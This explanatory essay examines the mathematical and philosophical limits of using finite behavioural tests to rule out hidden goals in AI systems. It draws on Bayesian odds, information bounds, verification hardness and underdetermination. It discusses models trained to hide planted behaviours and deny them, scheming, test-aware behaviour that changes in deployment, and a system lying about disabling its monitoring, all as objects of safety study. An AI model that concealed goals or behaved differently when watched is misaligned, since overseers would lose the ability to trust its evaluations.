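# What a finite number of tests can show about an AI system's hidden goals

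## Hypotheses, bits of evidence and hidden goals

Behavioural testing, also called black-box testing, means giving an AI system a finite number of inputs and judging it by its outputs alone. It includes benchmarks of set questions and red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to provoke bad conduct. Developers rely heavily on such tests when they decide whether a system is safe to release. They would like the tests to rule out hidden goals, which are objectives that guide a system's conduct in some situations and that its developers neither intended nor know of. How far a finite number of tests can do this is partly a mathematical question, which draws on probability theory and on information theory, the study of how much one can learn from a signal.

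The tester starts with several hypotheses and shifts belief among them after observing the system's outputs. Each hypothesis is a complete account of how the system might behave, including on inputs the tester never tries. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formally defines a hypothesis by the probability of each action after every possible history of interaction, whatever objectives or rules inside the system produce the action. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under a test if each possible result has the same probability under both.

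*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the possible hidden behaviours are few enough to list. It describes 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained not to confess it. An investigator, itself a language model, questions one of the 56 and then makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. The investigator knows there is something to find, whereas a developer with a new model does not know this and has no list of 14 candidates.

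### Updating on a pass

Prior odds compare how probable two hypotheses are before the test. If one patient in a hundred at a clinic has a certain disease, the prior odds that the next patient has it are 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under another. If a blood test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, joins the two:

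new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The patient with the positive result now has odds of 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. When results are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, which also calls the ratio a "Bayes factor", describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A result that is equally probable under a hypothesis and a competitor does not change the odds between them.

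The same reasoning applies if we replace the patient with an AI system. Suppose the prior odds that it has a hidden goal are 1 to 99. Suppose also that an aligned system, one that pursues what its developers intended, passes every test, while a system with the hidden goal passes each independent test half the time. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and ten passes have a ratio of (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024, which lowers the odds to 1 to 101,376. But if a system with the hidden goal always passes, each pass has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 99 no matter how many tests the system passes.

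Between these extremes the value of a pass varies enormously, although the tester's record of results looks the same in every row:

| Chance that a system with the hidden goal fails any one test | Odds of a hidden goal after ten passes | Passes needed to reach about 1 to 101,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 101,376 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 284 | 66 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 109 | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 100 | about 6,930 |
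| 0 | 1 to 99 | no number is enough |

The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often a misaligned system would have failed, so a report that a model passed 10,000 tests is hard to interpret without an estimate of that rate. The estimate has to come from evidence other than the passes themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a medical test result bears on a diagnosis only when combined with claims about how each disorder affects the test, and those claims need evidence of their own. Doctors can get that evidence from patients whose disease they have confirmed by other means. Nobody has a set of AI systems confirmed to have hidden goals that arose naturally, which is one reason researchers plant goals on purpose.

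The example also makes testing look more effective than it is, because it treats "the system has a hidden goal" as a single hypothesis. That claim covers many hypotheses, some easier to catch than others. Suppose the 1% is split evenly between a careless kind of system that fails half its tests and a careful kind that never fails any. Ten passes nearly rule out the careless kind but don't count against the careful kind, so the odds of a hidden goal fall from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 198. More tests of the same sort cannot lower them below that. In general, the prior probability of hidden goals that the tests cannot catch limits how far a long run of passes can lower the odds.

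How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the prior probability that the model has a hidden goal and on how much risk is tolerable. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* works through an example with a 20% prior probability that a model is scheming, meaning that it intentionally tries to subvert its developers' safety measures. The developer wants a procedure that blocks 95% of scheming models and only 10% of the others. To clear a model, the developer then needs evidence that is 18 times more likely if the model is not scheming than if it is (90% divided by 5%), which lowers the odds of scheming from 1:4 to 1:72. A method that is right nine times in ten for both kinds of model supplies a factor of only 9 and leaves the odds at 1:36.

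### One failure against many passes

In the example, an aligned system never fails, so a single failure has an infinite likelihood ratio and proves that the system is not aligned, while ten passes only make the hidden goal improbable.

Karl Popper described an asymmetry in universal claims such as "all ferrous metals respond to a magnetic field". A single piece of iron that does not respond refutes the claim, but no number of pieces that do respond can verify it, because the claim covers an unlimited number of cases. "This system never misbehaves" has the same form. Passed tests could prove it only if they covered every input the system might receive, and there are 10 to the power 80 possible prompts of just twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

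The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper separated the logic of refutation from its method. Logically, one counter-instance refutes a theory, but in practice any observation may be mistaken, so one apparent counter-instance need not. Similarly, one failed test need not show that an AI system has a hidden goal, because AI systems make plenty of innocent errors. If an aligned system fails one test in a hundred by accident and a system with the hidden goal fails one in two, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of the hidden goal. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, one failure raises the odds of the hidden goal to 50 to 99, or about one chance in three. This is alarming and well worth investigating, but the failure refutes the claim that the system never fails, not the claim that it is aligned.

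The other qualification is that lack of proof is a weaker complaint than it can sound, because engineers almost never have proof and often manage with odds like 1 to 101,000. Testers should worry more about the bottom row of the table, where passing is no evidence at all. Popper rejected induction and would not have turned a run of passes into a probability, but he did hold that a success counts in a theory's favour only if the prediction was "risky", meaning that it might well have come out false. Passing a test that a misaligned system would certainly pass does not meet that standard.

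### Measuring evidence in bits

Likelihood ratios are easier to compare in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. The base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio gives its size in bits, so multiplying ratios corresponds to adding bits. A pass that halves the odds provides one bit of evidence, ten such passes provide ten bits, and the factor of 20 in Redwood's example is a little over four bits.

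Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before learning the answer. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each one. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits because its result is easy to predict. For an investigator who had the list of fourteen planted behaviours in *AuditBench* and thought them equally likely, the entropy would be about 3.8 bits. Three yes-or-no answers could not distinguish all fourteen behaviours, since they form only eight patterns.

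Mutual information is the amount by which observing one thing reduces, on average, the entropy of another. A stopped clock has zero mutual information with the time of day. In the worked example, the tester starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the system has a hidden goal, which is 0.08 bits of uncertainty. One test that catches the goal half the time removes about 0.035 bits on average, and ten such tests remove nearly all the uncertainty. A test that the system would pass with or without the goal removes none.

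The word "bit" has two meanings here. The one bit is how far a single pass moves the odds. The 0.035 bits are the uncertainty the test removes on average, counting both passes and failures. That average is small because a tester who is already 99% sure has little uncertainty to remove. Ten bits of evidence against a hidden goal do not mean that the tester learned ten bits about whether the goal exists, because nobody can learn more than one bit on average about a yes-or-no question.

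### Which goal, any bad goal, and harm in use

When people argue about testing, they often conflate three questions: which goal the system has, whether it has any bad goal, and whether it will do harm in use. Answering one may not answer the others, and some may be harder to answer than others.

Identifying a system's goal means picking one hypothesis from a possibly enormous set. *AuditBench* poses a small version of this problem, and Santos-Grueiro poses the full one, calling a hypothesis verifiable under a test only if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to all the results. This standard is very demanding. If two models behave identically in every test and differ only in how they would sign off a letter that no tester asked for, neither hypothesis about which model is being tested is verifiable, even though nobody has any reason to care about the difference. So a proof that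 tests cannot identify a system's exact goal does not settle whether they can rule out the bad goals.

Whether a system has any bad goal is a yes-or-no question, and a tester can sometimes answer it without knowing which goal is at work. If a system lies about having disabled its own monitoring, that is strong evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody can work out what the system was trying to achieve. It is harder to show that a system has no bad goal. Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, compares the difficulty to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while rivals failed drug tests, and investigators exposed his sophisticated doping programme only years later. His clean record did little to show whether he was doping, because a rider who concealed doping well would have had the same record.

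Whether an AI system causes harm in use depends on more than its goals. A system with a bad goal may never get a chance to act on it, may lack the skill to do so, or may be stopped by safeguards. Harm can also come from mistakes by a system that has no bad goal. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. The tests provide little evidence about that owner's safety, even though the car has no hidden goal.

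The snow example depends on the difference between the evaluation distribution, the mix of inputs a system meets in tests, and the deployment distribution, the mix it meets in real use. Srivastava defines deployment risk as the average loss over the deployment distribution. If a trigger is an input feature that switches a system's behaviour from acceptable to unacceptable, the risk is the share of deployment inputs with the trigger times the average loss on those inputs, plus the share without it times the average loss on the rest. Suppose the system does harm whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise, and the trigger appears in one test input per thousand but one real input in ten. Testers can then accurately measure a failure rate of 0.1% on test inputs, even though the system will fail on 10% of real ones.

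If an AI system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), the difference between test and use may itself trigger a change in behaviour. This differs from the case of a car that meets snow after leaving the test track, since leaving the track doesn't cause the snow. Karnofsky also compares the problem to that of King Lear, whose daughters were loving for as long as he was deciding how to divide his kingdom. Lear could observe how they would treat him without power only by giving it up.

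### What the tester can observe

The arithmetic so far treats outputs as the only evidence. If two hypotheses predict the same outputs in the same tests, the likelihood ratio stays at 1, and the tester needs either different tests or a different kind of observation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes while processing an input), and retrain the model to see what behaviour emerges. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test findings.

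The categories matter to the counting because each one adds possible observations. Two hypotheses that predict the same outputs may still predict different activations, or one may be more consistent with what the training data contained. Casper and colleagues compare a black-box auditor to someone who must judge software without reading or modifying its source code. They report that, as of January 2024, the publicly known voluntary audits of leading proprietary systems by outsiders had mostly been black-box.

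## Proofs by counting: how many possibilities a finite test can separate

A test can sort hypotheses into no more groups than it has possible results. A yes-or-no question separates the hypotheses that predict "yes" from those that predict "no", but the answer can't distinguish between hypotheses in the same group. Several limits on testing build on this fact. The mathematics is mostly old and uncontroversial, but conclusions about AI systems need more care because each limit rests on assumptions that real tests may not meet.

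### The pigeonhole bound

If there are more pigeons than pigeonholes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Suppose a tester asks a system n yes-or-no questions, and each hypothesis is deterministic, meaning that it fixes every answer with certainty. Each question doubles the number of possible records of answers, so n questions have 2^n possible records. If the tester has more than 2^n hypotheses, at least two must predict the same record, and the test cannot separate them. For example, ten questions have 1,024 possible records, which is too few to separate 1,025 hypotheses.

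Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not raise this limit. Any such strategy can be represented as a decision tree, in which each answer leads to the next question and each complete series of answers ends at a leaf. *Learning Read-Once Functions Using Subcube Identity Queries* (2010) represents question-asking algorithms this way. A tree that is n questions deep has at most 2^n leaves, and each deterministic hypothesis leads to exactly one of them, so more than 2^n hypotheses cannot each have their own leaf. Picking questions at random doesn't help either, because once the random choices are made, the tester is following one particular tree.

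Adaptive questions help a tester get close to the limit. Suppose a system accepts every number above some secret threshold between 0 and 1 and rejects the rest. Nine questions at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can produce only ten different records, because a system that accepts one number also accepts all the larger ones. A tester who uses binary search, starting at 0.5 and halving the remaining range each time, can get 512 different records from nine questions, which is the full 2^9.

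A system with 16 possible inputs and two possible outputs, acceptable and unacceptable, could implement any of 2^16, or 65,536, functions. If a tester checks ten inputs and finds all ten outputs acceptable, 2^6, or 64, of those functions remain possible, because each of the other six outputs could still be either acceptable or unacceptable. Only one of the 64 gives acceptable outputs on every input. For any given untested input, 32 of them give an acceptable output and 32 do not, the same even split as before the test.

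The count would imply a 63 in 64 chance that the system misbehaves somewhere only if all 65,536 functions were equally likely at the start. Each output would then be as unrelated to the others as separate coin flips are, and nobody believes that trained systems are like this. The count does show that to learn about the eleventh input from the first ten, a tester needs some reason to think certain functions more probable than others, such as a preference for simple ones.

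The pigeonhole bound is also only a minimum, and some kinds of question require far more tests. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) analyses questions of the form "is it this one?". A "yes" ends the search, but a "no" eliminates only one candidate, so t such questions can sort candidates into at most t + 1 groups. Identifying one of the 65,536 functions this way could take 65,535 questions, while checking the inputs one by one takes 16. Identifying one of the fourteen planted behaviours in *AuditBench* could take 13 such guesses, compared with four questions that each split the remaining list roughly in half.

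### Noisy answers and Fano's inequality

Because language models usually pick their words partly at random, a surprising answer counts against a hypothesis without eliminating it. Fano's inequality is the version of the counting limit that covers this case. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that a statistical task is impossible, and arguably still the most versatile. If there are N equally likely hypotheses, and the test results carry I bits of mutual information about which one is true, then any method of guessing has

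error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N

where "error" is the probability that the guess is wrong.

The proof bounds the information needed to correct the tester's guess. The tester starts with log₂ N bits of uncertainty, and at least log₂ N − I bits remain after the results. Someone who knew the truth could remove the remaining uncertainty in two steps. They would first reveal whether the guess is right, which takes at most one bit. If the guess is wrong, they would then reveal which other hypothesis is true, which takes less than log₂ N bits. The second step is needed only as often as the tester errs, so log₂ N − I is at most 1 + error × log₂ N, and rearranging gives the inequality.

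Suppose there are 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, and the results carry 15 bits of information. However the tester analyses the results, the average error rate is then at least 1 − 16/20, or 20%. Getting it down to 10% takes at least 17 bits, and so at least 17 yes-or-no answers if the answers are always correct. If noise flips each answer 11% of the time, an answer carries at most half a bit, and the minimum rises to 34 answers. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of the bound for adaptive questions, in which the total information still cannot exceed the sum of what the individual answers carry.

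Fano's inequality limits a tester who must name the exact hypothesis, but the limit weakens quickly if a near miss is acceptable. Scarlett and Cevher handle near misses by dividing N by the largest number of hypotheses that count as close enough to any one guess. Suppose the million hypotheses fall into clusters of 1,024 whose internal differences don't matter. There are then about a thousand clusters, and log₂ of that number is about 10. With 15 bits of information, the lower bound on the probability of error becomes 1 − 16/10, which is negative and therefore no longer a constraint.

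The simple formula is also useless when there are only two hypotheses, because log₂ 2 is 1 and the right-hand side is never above zero. In a sharper version for two equally likely hypotheses, the entropy of the error rate must be at least 1 − I. With half a bit of information, the error rate is at least 11%. With zero bits, it is 50%.

### Agreement on tested inputs

Language models can give answers long enough that this counting limit alone doesn't make them hard to test. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 possible answers that are 100 tokens long, so one such answer could carry up to about 1,660 bits. Real text is far more predictable, but even at one bit per token, a 100-token answer would have 2^100 likely values. That is far more than a tester needs to separate a million hypotheses,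 provided that the hypotheses predict different answers.

The difficulty lies in that proviso. If the system with 16 inputs replied to each with 100 tokens of text instead of one of two outputs, ten checks could yield up to 16,600 bits. The tester would know ten answers in great detail, but would know no more about the six untested inputs than when each answer carried one bit. If two hypotheses agree on every input the tester tries, the results give no information about which is true, however long the answers are.

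The number of hypotheses is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to reach a verdict. A verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned" takes only one bit in principle. For example, a million misaligned hypotheses, each with a different goal, might all predict that the system will lie when asked whether it has copied its own weights to another computer. If an aligned system would tell the truth, that one question is enough to distinguish it from all the misaligned ones, although by Fano's inequality the tester still can't reliably identify a misaligned system's goal from the answer.

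Suppose there are only two hypotheses, one aligned and one misaligned, and they differ on a single prompt out of 10^80. By the pigeonhole bound, one question could be enough to separate them. It is enough if the tester knows which prompt to try, but otherwise the tester will almost certainly never find it.

Both situations can arise with the 16 inputs. To show that a system is acceptable on every input, a tester must check all 16, even though the verdict is only one bit, because any unchecked input could be the exception. Suppose instead that a second tester has good reason to believe that a misaligned system would fail on at least half the inputs. Such a system would look acceptable on five different inputs picked at random at most 1.3% of the time. The first tester could have made the same five observations, but lacked the assumption about how widely misaligned systems misbehave. A proof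 that finite testing can't establish alignment has to exclude such assumptions.

### Agarwal's trilemma

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) offers such a proof. Agarwal lists three properties we would want in a procedure that classifies systems as aligned or unaligned. The procedure is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, complete if it never fails an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal claims that no procedure can have all three properties when alignment means behaving correctly over an unlimited range of inputs.

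The running example is a threshold system like the one above. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Its alignment score is the share of inputs on which it outputs 1, which is 1 − θ. It counts as aligned if the score is at least 0.95. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and a system with θ = 0.06 is not, although the two give the same output for every x except those between 0.04 and 0.06.

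The argument then runs as follows:

1. A tractable procedure can make only a finite number of queries, n. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, so at least one interval must be 1/(n + 1) wide or wider.
2. Two systems whose thresholds both lie inside that interval give identical answers to every query, so the procedure must give them the same verdict.
3. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems also lies inside the interval, one of the two systems can be aligned and the other misaligned. Passing both is unsound, and failing both is incomplete.

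Agarwal also calculates how wide a range of aligned systems a sound procedure must wrongly reject. If the boundary is in the middle of the widest gap, the procedure rejects every aligned system in half of that gap, a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, it rejects every aligned system with a threshold between 0 and 0.05.

To extend the result beyond thresholds, Agarwal assumes that for every finite set of inputs there are two systems that agree on all of them and have different alignment scores. A second theorem, based on the difficulty of computation, holds that a procedure that is both sound and complete can't be tractable. Any two of the three properties are still compatible:

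| Property to give up | In the threshold example | With real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Query every fraction between 0 and 1, which takes forever | Solvers that work through every case, with a running time that can grow exponentially |
| Completeness | Certify only a limited region of inputs | Methods that compute guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over such a region |
| Soundness | Pass everything, including a system with θ = 0.99 | Benchmarks, red-teaming and other current evaluations |

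Agarwal concludes that anyone making a safety claim should state which property they have relaxed and which inputs the claim covers. This is good advice whether or not the theorems hold in full generality.

### Knowing where to look

In the threshold example, the standard for alignment is public, so the tester knows that the boundary is at 0.05 and can put a query there. The system with θ = 0.04 outputs 1, and the system with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. That single query gives the right verdict for every possible threshold except exactly 0.05, where the system is aligned but outputs 0. The proof gets its wide gap by fixing the queries first and placing the boundary afterwards, so it describes a tester who doesn't know where aligned and misaligned systems differ. Testers of language models are usually in that position, so the proof's conclusion may well apply to them too, but their difficulty is that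 they don't know where to look, not simply that their tests are finite.

The figure of 1/(n + 1) also depends on the tester choosing all the queries in advance. Any n queries leave a gap that wide somewhere, but binary search leaves its wide gaps where earlier answers have already ruled out the threshold. Nine adaptive queries narrow the threshold to an interval of width 1/512, compared with 1/10 for nine evenly spaced queries. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses the same class of systems as its standard example of easy learning. To locate the threshold to within ε, a learner who sees random examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them, while a learner who chooses queries needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an accuracy of 0.001, the first learner needs roughly a thousand examples and the second roughly ten queries.

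Beyond the threshold example, there is little left to prove once we assume that every finite set of inputs has an aligned and a misaligned system that agree on it. Agarwal's version of this assumption is slightly too weak, because two systems can have different scores, say 0.97 and 0.98, and both be aligned. The assumption is easy to strengthen, but whether the stronger version holds depends on which systems training could plausibly produce, and the preprint doesn't address that.

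The argument also doesn't cover a tester who can read the system. Someone who opens the file and sees θ = 0.04 doesn't need any queries. Agarwal's definition lets a procedure take the whole system as its input, but the proof limits it to what it can learn from queries. Agarwal claims that the two barriers are independent, so the shortage of queries would remain even if the computational difficulty disappeared. That holds only for black-box testing. Without the computational difficulty, a tester with white-box access could calculate the verdict from the weights.

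Agarwal's experiment has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then applied interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network to get a guaranteed lower bound on its output. The method certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the inconclusive results reflect how loose the method is. A network this small is easy to check completely. Its 32 hidden units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the output changes linearly within each piece, so a program can find the exact minimum by checking the corners.

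### Verification when the tester can read the program

For someone who has the weights, the relevant obstacle is computational. Its most general form is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. "Never produces a harmful output" would be such a property if someone could define harm precisely.

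Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain by contradiction why no perfect verifier of alignment can exist. If one existed, a programmer could write a system that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the system's own code. The system would misbehave if the verdict were "aligned" and behave well if it were "misaligned", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

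This rules out a single method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular program. Rice's theorem also applies to the property "sorts every list correctly", yet computer scientists have proved many sorting programs correct. Agarwal uses sorting as an example of a real guarantee.

Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. Agarwal acknowledges that language models don't strictly qualify, because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and finite numerical precision. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are far from being universal computers when their arithmetic precision grows only slowly with input length. Transformers in use have fixed precision, which is even more restrictive. Melo and colleagues point out that if a network takes inputs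 of L bits and always finishes, a tester could in principle settle the question by checking all 2^L inputs. The question is therefore decidable, but no computer could finish checking inputs of any realistic length.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one fixed finite system is decidable but thinks this helps little. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems, and a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. This is a reasonable worry about self-modifying systems, but a developer checking one fixed set of weights before release does not need a certificate for every possible successor. A certificate for those weights would no longer apply once the weights changed.

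For finite models, the more relevant results concern how long verification takes. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether any input makes a given transformer output 1. If an output of 1 stands for an unacceptable action, this is what a tester wants to know. The question is undecidable for an idealised version of encoders, which are transformers that classify a text instead of continuing it. Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable but at least NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method. With fixed-precision arithmetic and no limit on length, they prove a stronger form of hardness that rules out any polynomial-time method.

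Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, so they imply that every method will be slow on some networks but don't establish how it will perform on the network a developer has built. Researchers test this in an annual competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A typical task is to prove that a network for recognising handwritten digits gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. Seven tools made the final ranking. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

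A further difficulty is that nobody knows how to express "has no hidden goal" mathematically, the way we can express "every image this close to that one gets the same label." *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that methods for turning plain-language rules into formal ones usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. A system could then be proved to obey a mistranslated rule, and people who trusted that proof would be worse off than if they had no proof.

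Yao (2025) draws much stronger conclusions in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, a form of worst-case hardness closely related to NP-hardness, and that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Even if the first claim were correct, it would not support the second, because developers don't need a method that can verify every conceivable system. They can try to build a system that is easy to verify. Melo and colleagues suggest assembling systems from components already proved safe, or running every output past a judge program that replaces bad outputs with a harmless default. The second design is safe by construction, but only as the judge defines "safe", and they admit that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

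### When a few questions are enough

Binary search is a hopeful precedent for a black-box tester, and it works because thresholds form a highly structured class. If the system accepts 0.3, it must accept everything above 0.3, so one answer determines infinitely many others. The 65,536 functions on 16 inputs have no such structure. Learning theorists measure this difference with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class of hypotheses shatters a set of inputs if it contains a hypothesis for every possible way of labelling them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class of all functions on 16 inputs has a VC dimension of 16. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, since no threshold system accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger.

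A low VC dimension makes it safer to generalise from a sample. Suppose a tester searches a class of hypotheses for the one that best fits n random observations. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives a standard bound on the difference between how well a hypothesis fits the sample and how well it fits the distribution the sample came from. For a class of VC dimension d, the bound is proportional to √(d/n). Quadrupling the number of observations halves the bound, and a class with a hundred times the VC dimension needs a hundred times as many observations to get the same bound.

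Good average accuracy is not enough if the failure that matters is rare. Wang and Dughmi describe a class in which each hypothesis outputs 1 on exactly one of n inputs and 0 on the rest. Its VC dimension is also 1, because no hypothesis outputs 1 on two inputs. Yet finding the special input takes on the order of n queries, since nearly every query returns 0 and eliminates only one candidate. Finding a rare trigger is the same problem as the earlier "is it this one?" problem.

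The star number measures what the VC dimension misses here. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a base hypothesis, such as a system that behaves acceptably everywhere, and, for each input in the set, a variant that differs from the base on that input and no other in the set. For thresholds it is 2. If a class contains an aligned system and, for each input, a system that misbehaves on that input alone, the star number equals the number of inputs, and no tester can confirm the aligned system without trying them all. The two measures can be far apart even in ordinary classes. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) considers rules that compare one feature of an input with a cut-off. With d features to choose from, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of d, but the star number is 2d.

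It can also matter whether testers may make up their own inputs. Wang and Dughmi report that when testers must choose from a fixed pool, the number of queries can grow as slowly as log(1/ε) only if the star number is finite. Classifiers that separate points on a plane with a straight line have an infinite star number, but a tester who can query any point on the plane can still locate the line with on the order of log(1/ε) queries. A benchmark resembles the fixed pool, while red-teamers can write their own prompts. This freedom doesn't always help. If the system outputs 1 only within some short interval, the tester still has to find a point inside it before narrowing down its endpoints.

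Assumptions about a system's structure can be stronger or weaker, and the number of tests needed varies with them. A decision tree classifies an input by checking its yes-or-no features one at a time, and the tree's depth is the largest number of features it checks. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) states that identifying a tree of depth d over n features takes at least on the order of 2^d × log n queries. With 1,000 features, this minimum is around 80 for trees of depth 3, although there are 2^1,000 possible inputs. For trees of depth 20 it is around ten million, because a tree that deep can treat one particular combination of values for 20 features differently from all the others.

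Large neural networks are nearer to the unstructured end. Most of them can fit any labels on a finite set of training examples, as Yao notes, so their VC dimension must be large. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that models with a VC dimension above 1,600 are highly manipulable under random audits, which means their owners can change the models' behavior a lot without changing the answers the auditor saw. It adds that the VC dimension is difficult to estimate in practice. Knowing only that a system is a neural network, a tester can't assume that a few well-chosen questions will settle how it behaves elsewhere. Any reason to expect this has to come from how training selects among the functions the network could represent.

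## Philosophical argument: do more misaligned possibilities make misalignment likely?

Any finite set of tests fails to rule out some misaligned hypotheses, either because of the pigeonhole bound or because the tester never tried the inputs on which they differ from aligned ones. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers argue that if many more misaligned systems than aligned ones would pass the same tests, then a system that has passed is still likely to be misaligned. This argument infers probability from number, so it needs a premise about how probable each hypothesis is, and most of the dispute is about where that premise could come from.

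### Grue emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. Because T is still to come, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after T. Observing another green emerald before T has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two hypotheses, so it doesn't favor either.

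Hardly anyone believes that emeralds are grue, but it is hard to say why not. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on the language we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before T, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before T, and bleen otherwise", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions. But that is a fact about the history of our language, and it is not obvious why it should be a guide to the color of emeralds.

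Philosophers call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by data. Saul Kripke's version is closer to AI because it concerns rules. Kripke defined "quus" as a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit "quus" as well as "plus".

Underdetermination limits what the data can rule out, but it doesn't imply that grue is as probable as green. Still less does it imply that emeralds will probably turn out blue, even though there are infinitely many choices of T and only one "green". If counting hypotheses in this way were a sound guide to probability, nobody could expect bread to keep nourishing people or bridges to keep standing.

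### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes this inference about language models. He presented it as a proof in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it for general readers in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). His example compares two functions, "tell humans the truth" and "tell humans the truth until I gain power ...". All data from before that date fit both. The date has since passed, which rules out the second function but not versions of it with later dates.

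The argument has roughly four steps:

1. A language model could meet an unlimited range of prompts and situations, so it could have learned any of infinitely many functions.
2. Researchers can only ever check a tiny part of that range. No safety test has covered a model that really had power over humanity, for instance.
3. For every aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned functions fit it too, because they match the aligned one up to some time or condition and then depart from it.
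4. Misalignment is therefore always vastly more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

The first three steps need only small corrections. Arvan estimates that ChatGPT has 1.75 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they have at most 2^(28 trillion) possible settings, which is a finite number. A language model with fixed weights also has no clock, so it can change its behavior on a set date only if the input reveals the date, and a tester can put a false date in the prompt. Neither correction helps the tester much, because there are still far too many settings to search, and real power over humanity is much harder to fake than a date.

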